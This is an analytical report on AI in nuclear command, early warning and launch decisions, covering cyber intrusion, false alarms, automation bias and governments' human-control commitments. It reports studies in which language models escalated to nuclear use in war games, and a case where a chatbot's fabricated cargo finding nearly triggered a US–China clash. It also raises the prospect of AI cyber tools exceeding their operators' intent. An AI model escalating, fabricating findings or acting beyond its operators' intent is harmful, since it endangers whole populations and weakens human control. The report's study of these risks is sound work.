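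AI might reduce the need to wait. If a model can break into an unfamiliar network in 15 hours, the attacker could start the day before the strike, leaving little time for anyone to discover the intrusion. This seems to be the strongest reason to think that AI changes the problem. But the attacker would still rely on a model to find new flaws on schedule in several networks at once, while the victim was probably watching more closely because of the crisis. The attacker would also struggle to predict how long the disruption would last. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker would have to practise on a replica of the network, which can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

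Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own systems first, and they can test the real system. The Federation of American Scientists lists this defensive use among the lower-risk uses of AI in the nuclear field. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI was already entering NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear operations were not the Pentagon's main priority for AI.

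Finding a flaw is easier than fixing it in a system that can never be switched off. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix flaws within hours and disconnect old systems that they can't update or monitor. A company can do that over a weekend, but American NC3 has to work at all times, including during a nuclear attack, and a hurried update could disable a launch communication link just as an attack would. So AI might discover flaws in old military equipment much faster than anyone can safely repair them, at least for some years. Defenders may not be able to keep up, even with equally good AI.

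### When no order arrives

Some countries have planned for losing their leaders or communications. Each British ballistic missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain instructions to retaliate, so cutting every link to the submarine wouldn't necessarily prevent it from retaliating. Russia has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is dead.

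An attacker could try to get around the letter by faking normal signals so that Britain seemed to be still functioning, but the imitation would have to remain convincing for as long as the submarine could stay at sea. A more worrying possibility is that a cyberattack or technical failure cuts off communications during a crisis, and a captain wrongly concludes that the country has been destroyed when it has only lost its transmitters. Fallback arrangements like this make attacking NC3 much less attractive, but they depend on someone with very little information judging the situation correctly.

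### Mistaking an intrusion for a first strike

The American satellites that carry nuclear orders also carry messages for conventional forces, an overlap analysts call entanglement. In a conventional war, China might attack these satellites' networks only to stop American ships from coordinating, but American officials would see an attack on part of their nuclear command system. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials describe any attack on this system as highly escalatory.

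Spying can cause the same alarm, because a hidden program that copies messages today may be able to block them tomorrow. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is preparing a first strike. It believes that a rival preparing one would be 90% likely to have broken into its satellite network, and that a rival with no such plan would be 30% likely to have done so anyway. If it then discovers an intruder, its estimate should rise to about 14%:

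(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%.

That is unpleasant but probably manageable. In a crisis, when the government already puts the chance at 30%, the same discovery raises it to about 56%. If losses would be a hundred times the possible gain, this increase lowers how confident the government must be that its own first strike would succeed, from about 69% to about 43%. Even a government that never considers striking first might move its launchers out of their bases or give junior commanders authority to fire, and its rival would see some of these moves.

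An intrusion into nuclear command and control can be dangerous even if it fails. A failed attack that the victim discovers may be worse than a successful one that goes unnoticed, and cheap AI makes attempts more likely. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A government that found an intruder in its command network would then have more suspects, some of whom might want that government to blame a nuclear rival.

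An AI system might also go further than its operators intended. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the system malfunctioned or followed orders. She wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes banning autonomous attacks on these systems and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents.

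A hotline could help if the two governments used it before either reacted, though a country planning a first strike would also call the intrusion an accident. Sisson's rule would reduce accidental attacks, but it would still let a person order an attack, and neither government could easily check whether a human had approved an intrusion. Separating nuclear communications from conventional ones would probably do more good, and each country could do it without trusting the other. However, each would have to pay for two sets of satellites, and its rival would know exactly which ones carry nuclear orders.

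## Does AI make early warning of nuclear attack more or less reliable?

A government that detects an attack in time can get its bombers off the ground and its leaders out of the capital. It can also fire its land-based missiles before the attacker's warheads reach them, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. AI could probably prevent some false alarms, especially those caused by faults engineers already understand. It is less likely to catch a new kind of error, and leaders might trust its warnings more than they should.

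### Minutes to decide

American satellites detect a launch within about a minute, but ground radars can't confirm it until several minutes later. Officers judge whether the alarm could be real and, if they can't rule it out, call the president.

If the officers take roughly five minutes, getting the president and advisers on a call takes another five, and launch crews need the last five to receive an order and fire, a 28-minute flight leaves about 12 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 14 minutes, which leaves no time to decide. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist quoted in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, thinks hypersonic weapons and ways of evading radar could shrink the window to three minutes.

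Both American and Russian forces stand ready to launch once they detect enemy missiles in the air, according to Digi24's *Apocalipsa deepfake și „halucinațiile” inteligenței artificiale*, and American law doesn't require the president to consult anyone first. A government that waits out an alarm learns whether it was false by seeing whether warheads land. Under launch on warning, leaders must decide before then, and they can't recall a ballistic missile once it is launched.

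The United States has less need to hurry than this suggests, because its submarines could still retaliate even if an attack destroyed every silo. Russia relies more on land-based missiles and would lose more by waiting.

### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland indicated a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Orlando explains that the radar's signals had bounced off the Moon rising over Norway. The equipment was working, but its designers had evidently not allowed for signals reflected by the Moon.

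In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and officers' screens showed a massive Soviet attack. They found the mistake by directly checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the screens show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Some bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the attack wasn't real.

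The best-known case is from September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre outside Moscow. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the warning system showed five American missiles at its highest confidence level. Soviet satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov judged the alarm false because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

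In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a real rocket off Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the crews. The alarm went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

AI might well have caught the 1980 fault, because the numbers on the screens made no sense. It might also have recognised the 1983 reflections if engineers had trained it on similar ones. It would probably have done worse in 1979, because the exercise data was designed to look like an attack. In 1995 the radar crews correctly detected a rocket, but they needed the letter from Norway announcing the launch.

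These cases may make human judgement look better than it is, because if an officer had judged wrongly in one of them, there might be nobody left to record it.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm from a very reliable system can still be almost certainly false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then the chance that an alarm is real is

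*P* = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Suppose the chance of an attack today is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1%. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm means a chance of about 91%. The table also shows these chances if AI makes false alarms ten times rarer.

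| Chance of attack that day | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 9% |
| One in a thousand | 91% | 99% |

A plausible rate for serious false alarms is one per country every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. The five above occurred in two countries over about 66 years, which is roughly that rate, although there may have been others that neither government disclosed.

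In peacetime, about ten out of eleven alarms from even the improved system would be false, so officers would still need to doubt them. The crisis figures also assume that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in peacetime, but they might be, because rivals in a crisis move their forces, hold exercises and try to deceive each other's sensors. A tenfold increase in false alarms would cancel AI's improvement. Without that improvement, the same increase would mean there was only about a 50% chance that an alarm in a crisis was real.

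A second kind of sensor makes early warning much more reliable. Suppose a satellite alarm in a crisis has put the chance of attack at 91%, and the radars are right 99% of the time, whether or not there is an attack. If the radars also detect missiles, the chance rises to 99.9%. If they detect nothing, it falls to about 9%. Waiting a few minutes for the radars improves the warning more than a tenfold improvement in the satellites would.

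Fewer false alarms could also make an accidental war more likely. A president who thinks that launching at a false alarm would be 50 times worse than losing the silos in a real attack should launch only if the chance of attack is above 98%. With the old system, an alarm in a crisis means a 91% chance of attack, so the president waits. With the better system, the chance is 99%, so the president launches, and about one time in a hundred the alarm is false. For a president who would have launched at 91% anyway, the better system makes a mistaken launch ten times less likely. The benefit of better warning therefore depends on leaders not using it as a reason to act sooner.

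### What AI could improve

American warning systems already rely heavily on automation to process infrared and radar data, so AI would mostly replace older software. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, calls the added risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from the existing system. He thinks AI could assess a possible attack faster by comparing sensor data with records of earlier launches.

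Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment, which is the kind of help officers needed in 1980.

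Saving time might be just as valuable. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders longer to decide. In the 28-minute example, cutting the officers' assessment from five minutes to one would raise the president's time from 12 minutes to 16. But AI can't make a missile appear on radar sooner, and the radar check is worth waiting for. The saved minutes also help only if they go to the president. One panelist at the roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives governments time to talk to each other.

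Long also suggests feeding intelligence about a rival's nuclear readiness and patrols into the assessment. This could help, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. In the table, the crisis alone moves the answer from 1% to 91%. If the software allows for the crisis and the president allows for it again, weak evidence from the sensors could look conclusive.

Some newer work aims to give warning before anyone launches. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, says AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* points to contracts and government documents suggesting that AI is entering systems that predict launches and identify targets that could be attacked to prevent them. Days of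 warning would help diplomacy. But radar can't confirm or refute a prediction before a missile is in the air, and a government that used force because of the prediction would be attacking first.

### No real attacks to learn from

Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system on test launches, space launches and simulations. Test launches are good examples of what one missile looks like, but they are much less useful for showing what hundreds would look like at once, perhaps launched from unexpected places and accompanied by jamming. Simulations of such an attack depend on what their designers think an attacker would do.

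The system is also hard to test because the events that could cause a false alarm are rare. To be 95% confident from operation alone that it gives a false alarm less than once in 100,000 days, a government would have to run it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without one. Engineers can replay old sensor recordings much faster than that, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred. A system trained before 1960 on years of radar data without echoes from the Moon could still have mistaken the rising Moon for an attack.

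A high confidence score is weak evidence that an attack is real. The false warnings of 1960 and 1983 were both issued with close to maximum confidence, and neither came from machine learning. The US Air Force's experimental targeting program also gave wrong answers with high confidence when its engineers changed the viewing angle. Newer models may be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but only an actual attack could test this fully.

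An enemy or a third party could also cause an error deliberately, by hacking the data or creating signals that the software misreads. Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) adds the risk that AI could "hallucinate" an attack, confidently reporting one that isn't happening. According to a summary by Dnes.bg, *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, she wants people to stay in control of early warning until engineers can prevent both problems. Hallucination is mainly a problem of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A narrow program that sorts radar tracks can also be wrong, but it won't generate a plausible story to go with its mistake, so it matters a lot which of the two a government uses for early warning.

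Agahi identifies a more basic limit, since detecting a launch is a different task from recognising a threat. Petrov had no better data than his computer, but he used his knowledge of how a superpower would start a nuclear war, which the infrared readings did not contain.

### When operators trust the machine

Human assessment protects against false alarms only if people are willing to overrule the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence.

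Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse at monitoring the instruments than those who had no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were completely accurate.

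Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a more military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The results are moderately encouraging for warning officers, because the military can train them, but less so for presidents, who probably know only a little about AI.

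Neither experiment involved nuclear warning crews, and participants faced almost no consequences for a wrong answer. An officer who might start a nuclear war could be much more careful, or might feel less able to reject the computer's assessment. At least one case from combat was deadly. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

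Automation bias could wipe out AI's advantage. If the old system gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days and officers catch nine out of ten, a false alarm reaches the president once in 100,000 days. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but officers trust it so completely that they catch none, a false alarm still reaches the president once in 100,000 days, with everyone in the room believing it.

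Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted the government to test people and AI together, not just the model. Commanders could keep officers alert by planting errors in exercises, but they would need to keep exercise data well away from the live system, where it caused a false alarm in 1979. Officers also need to see the satellite and radar data separately. If AI merges everything into one score, they can't make the comparison that exposed the 1979 alarm as false.

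### False reports from outside the warning system

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found that it was false. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four people familiar with it.

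An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. According to Report's *Ошибка ИИ могла спровоцировать военный конфликт между США и КНР* (2026), the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which American forces usually trust. The second step may have done as much harm as the first, because it removed any sign that the claim came from a chatbot. Charter 97's *Ошибка ИИ едва не привела к войне между США и Китаем* (2026) adds that military units use different AI systems and have no common standard for checking the results.

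Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems a stretch, since many decisions lie between boarding a ship and launching nuclear missiles. But the incident could easily have started a crisis, which would make any later alarm look more likely to be a real attack. If the false report had raised the chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, an unrelated radar fault the next day would have looked 91% likely to be an attack.

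Deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings) could have the same effect. Dumbacher cites a 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and a 2023 fake in which Vladimir Putin announced a full mobilisation. She worries that a fake could convince a leader that a rival was about to strike first, or that a routine missile test was the start of an attack. President Trump has reposted deepfakes on social media, so one could plausibly reach a president without passing through an intelligence agency.

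A fake video can't produce heat on an infrared satellite or an echo on a radar. It would be most dangerous in the minutes after a false alarm from these sensors, when it might seem to confirm an attack, or in the days before one, when it could persuade leaders to expect war. Governments can also spread false nuclear claims on purpose. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an article in which Polina Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in an October 2022 campaign about a supposed "dirty bomb", and that the campaign risked war between Russia and NATO.

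A president can always ask whether the satellites and radars have detected anything. This is a good defence against a false report that an attack is under way, but it is no help against fake evidence that one is coming the next day, because there would be no missiles to detect yet.

### What the nuclear powers use today

The Federation of American Scientists roundtable identified eight uses for AI in nuclear systems: weapons research, monitoring (which includes early warning), decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces, and directing forces. Participants saw much less risk in research than in decision support. They also said some parts of American nuclear command, control and communications already used AI. Long gives a related example from planning, where machine-learning tools help process the satellite images American forces use to choose targets.

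In their June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp said the Pentagon was focusing more on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work than on its nuclear uses. That is only partly reassuring, because the report about the Chinese ship came from intelligence analysis.

US Strategic Command has said openly that it wants to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, its commander in October 2024, said it was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios", with people in charge. In the same speech, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) called for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models and into AI's "indirect integration" into nuclear decisions. His successor, Correll, wants to combine data from space sensors and intelligence sources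 to detect threats better, but says the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on nuclear policy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications and will be "hugely beneficial" to warning and detection. He thinks only the decision to use nuclear weapons has to stay with the president. But a president with 12 minutes to decide will depend heavily on what the warning system shows, so it is hard to keep that decision separate from AI's role in warning.

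Much less is public about Russia and China. Russia's Soviet-era Perimeter system shows that it has been willing to automate part of its retaliation, but reveals little about how it now uses AI to detect attacks. According to the Arms Control Association, China said in a November 2025 white paper that it was improving its "strategic early warning", but that statement doesn't make clear what part AI plays.

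The Pentagon has said for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning. Launching on warning would require China to keep more warheads on its missiles in peacetime and rely on a newer warning system with fewer years of data. It would also mean one more country could act on a false alarm. If Russia, China and the United States each had a false alarm every 10,000 days, there would be one about every nine years.

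## What happens when AI advises on nuclear use or controls the launch?

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But AI can still influence that decision a great deal by summarising the intelligence a leader reads or drawing up the options a leader chooses from. A government might also automate a launch, because a threat that nobody can call off is easier to believe. Bad advice seems much more likely than an automated launch, since militaries already use AI for analysis, but an automated launch would be worse because nobody could correct a mistake.

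### From summaries to automatic launch

*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could help start a war. In the first, a decision-support system makes predictions or recommendations, and people decide what to do. In the second, an automated defence acts without a human decision, for instance by responding to a cyberattack.

AI can support nuclear decisions in several ways. A model that summarises intelligence can leave out the one report that casts doubt on the others. A model that forecasts a rival's next move can make an attack look more likely than the evidence supports. A model that ranks military options affects the decision most directly, because a president with 12 minutes to decide may consider only the first few. In each case a person still formally decides, but may know very little about what the software left out.

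In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may get AI-generated lists of responses that omit more creative solutions. The best response to a doubtful alarm might be to phone the rival's leader and ask what is going on, but a program that compares military strikes wouldn't list that option.

Erskine and Miller add that language models write so fluently that people believe they seek the truth and weigh their advice, which Erskine and Miller think models don't do. This belief worsens automation bias and lets leaders feel that the machine shares the responsibility. The danger remains even if today's models can reason, as many people think they can, because a leader who had received good advice from a model 99 times would probably be less careful the hundredth time.

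### War games between AI models

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In war games that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use (recounted in Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Developers have replaced those models several times since.

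In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers that loosely resembled the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell this had happened.

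Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made extreme moves that simulated accidents turned into all-out war.

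Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats or strikes. Eight of the available actions involved a concession, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Anyone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it restrained, but a real warning of nuclear attack always comes with a deadline.

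### How much the games reveal about real advice

The game's rules probably explain much of the alarming 95% figure. The side that chose the more aggressive action in a turn gained territory, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A side that gained enough territory won the game. Nuclear weapons damaged both sides' forces, but dead civilians didn't count against the winner. A model playing to win therefore had a good reason to escalate that an adviser to a real president wouldn't have.

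The figure also counts games, and an average game contained about 31 separate decisions. If models chose nuclear use only 2% of the time, independently at each decision, it would still occur in about 47% of games:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

Jensen and colleagues set a task closer to giving advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in scenarios written by two international relations experts, 76 of which were about how far to escalate a crisis. The models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of their answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference in tasks probably explains much of the difference in results.

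The models' inconsistency is more worrying than their averages. Each model answered every question five times but gave the same answer each time on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time in response to a particular question. Staff who ask five times have a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An official who already wanted to make a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then present its answer as independent support.

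Nuclear recommendations also vary by model. Nuclear threats or nuclear use made up 8% of the escalation answers from ERNIE and 23% of those from GLM, both Chinese models. If leaders followed the advice 90% of the time in crises like these, switching from ERNIE to GLM would raise the share of crises in which they followed a nuclear recommendation from about 7% to about 21%. This could happen without any leader deciding to make more nuclear threats, for example if a purchasing office switched models to save money.

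Small changes to a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The country being advised mattered more, with an average rate across models of 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

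The researchers also checked whether their list of options was too short. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. This gives some support to Kimball's worry about menus, because a leader who saw only the original list would have missed those suggestions.

Neither study included human players, so neither can show that models are more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in 2024, using a US–China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. But those models are now old, and nobody knows how often an expert asked the same question five times would give the same answer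 each time. There is therefore stronger evidence that models' advice is unreliable than that it is warlike.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is Perimeter, the Soviet system also called Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and couldn't reach the country's leaders, it automatically gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official who operated the system.

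Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, in most accounts, Perimeter would alert the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would automatically transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order, but people would still carry out the launch. Perimeter didn't use AI, and experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

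Perimeter needed two things to go wrong before it could cause an accidental launch. Suppose its sensors wrongly detected an attack on one day in 10,000, and communications with the leadership failed on one day in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would happen on the same day about once in 27,000 years. A cyberattack that forged the sensor data and cut the communications would cause both at once.

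A system that can retaliate after a country's leaders are killed could make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trust it can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand, an automatic system for nuclear retaliation, to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. Without one, a rival might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president and the likely successors before any of them gave an order.

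But the United States already has flying command posts, and submarines that can wait while a surviving successor takes charge. Britain has its letters of last resort. These arrangements can fail too, but they don't depend on a sensor correctly recognising a nuclear attack. The case for a dead hand is stronger for a country whose weapons might not survive long enough for a successor to use them.

### Why an automatic threat is easier to believe

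Perimeter was meant to deter an attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could use automation to help it conquer a neighbour. Russia might invade Estonia, for example, and threaten NATO with nuclear weapons if it intervened. NATO would have reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia and break a strong norm against any use of nuclear weapons. If a computer controlled the launch, Russia's leaders would no longer have to decide whether to carry out the threat.

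Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with a nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. When Russia automated the threat in the scenario, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

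Suppose, for illustration, that NATO thinks a nuclear attack would be 100 times as bad for it as saving Estonia would be good. It should then intervene only if the chance of a nuclear attack is below about 1%. If it puts the chance that Russia's leaders would launch at 0.5%, it intervenes.

Russia then announces that a computer will launch the missiles. NATO thinks there is only a 10% chance that this is true, and that even a real system would work only 90% of the time. The chance of a nuclear attack still rises to about 9%:

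0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 9%.

NATO should now back down, even though it thinks Russia is probably bluffing.

The survey may overstate how well this would work in practice. The scenario told respondents that Russia had automated its threat, but a real government would want evidence. Russia could secretly keep an off switch, and it couldn't fully prove that the system would launch automatically without actually launching a nuclear weapon. NATO would also know that any aggressor could gain by pretending to have such a system, which is a reason to put the chance much lower than 10%. In this example, the chance would have to be about 0.6% or lower for NATO to intervene.

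### No way to call it back

Removing human control also removes the chance to correct an error. People stopped all five of the false alarms described earlier from leading to a launch. If an automatic system had a false alarm once every 10,000 days on average and nobody could intervene, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 0.3% in a month, 3.6% in a year and 31% in ten years. If false alarms became ten times more common during a war, the chance in a month would rise to about 3%.

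Those figures are for recognising a missile attack. The threat over Estonia would require a harder judgement, because the system would have to recognise a NATO intervention, which could mean sending a division, flying in supplies or sharing intelligence. If the system responded to all of these, a single supply flight could start a nuclear war, but if it responded only to a large ground force, NATO would be free to do everything else. A human leader can leave the red line vague and decide later, but a programmer has to define it in advance.

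Horowitz points out that leaders usually want to keep their freedom to choose so that they can control escalation. This is a strong reason to expect few governments to build a system that lets AI control a nuclear launch, but it applies less to a leader who is losing a war and has run out of other threats.

### Which governments would take the risk?

Horowitz argues that the danger depends on how good AI is and on what governments believe about it. He describes three stages. When a technology is new, people often expect too much of it, which leads to automation bias. After it disappoints them, they may trust it less than it deserves, even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations come to match what it can do.

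The danger is greatest in the overconfident stage, when a military might rely on a warning system that isn't ready. But too little trust can also do harm, because officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm, much as Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust might still be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

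Governments may be cautious about giving AI a role in nuclear decisions. Militaries test their systems strictly, want them to work, and like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of American nuclear bombers, said the new B-21 would have a crew and that he particularly liked having one for nuclear missions. Russia is the main exception because of Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone.

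The risk of accidents also depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves slowly, militaries will probably decide that it isn't ready. If it improves quickly, Horowitz thinks accidents may become less likely because systems will be more reliable. He sees the greatest risk when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy AI but researchers haven't solved serious reliability problems.

His argument about fast progress seems too optimistic, at least for language models. People learn how far to trust a system by using it, and Jensen and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the versions they tested. If developers replace a model every few months, officers will have to keep learning how a new one behaves.

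Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its second-strike capability matters most in whether it chooses automation. A government that trusts its submarines to survive has little reason to accept the risks. North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted. Autocrats have another motive, because software won't refuse an order the way a soldier might. Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test these predictions.

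If he is right, AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever being able to find a mobile launcher. A government that wrongly believed its rival's AI could find its launchers might try to protect itself by automating retaliation or giving junior commanders permission to fire.

### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed in Lima the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Saltini and Pan (2024) report in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, has the most complete list of such commitments. It covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

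| State | What it has said | Does this cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Humans will control all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022, jointly with the United States) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over nuclear use, and endorsed a 2024 summit document with wording similar to the British and French commitment | Yes, through the summit document |
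| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear |
| China | Humans must take ultimate responsibility and keep relevant weapons systems under their control (2025) | Not explicitly |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (2026) | Not explicitly |

A president who personally chose from a list of options written by AI would satisfy the US–China statement. The American, British and French wording is wider because it includes the word "informing", so it should also cover the writing of the list, at least if that counts as "critical". American law is narrower. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That policy does not cover who prepared the information behind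 the decision.

The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain and invited governments to comment. In its reply, Pakistan urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse meaningful human control. Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it.

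In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican went further in what became known as the Rome Declaration. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and asks nuclear-armed states to review how vulnerable their forces are to manipulation by AI. The declaration binds no government, and negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as reckless.

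### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Under definitions the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise an attack on them, and "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but the operator can stop it. These definitions work reasonably well for a drone, but they don't specify how long a president should have to decide, or whether anyone should check the AI's summary against the original reports.

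Petrov would still have counted as a human in the loop in 1983 if he had simply passed the computer's warning to his superiors. A rule that only requires a person to approve the launch doesn't ensure that anyone knows enough to doubt the warning or feels able to say so.

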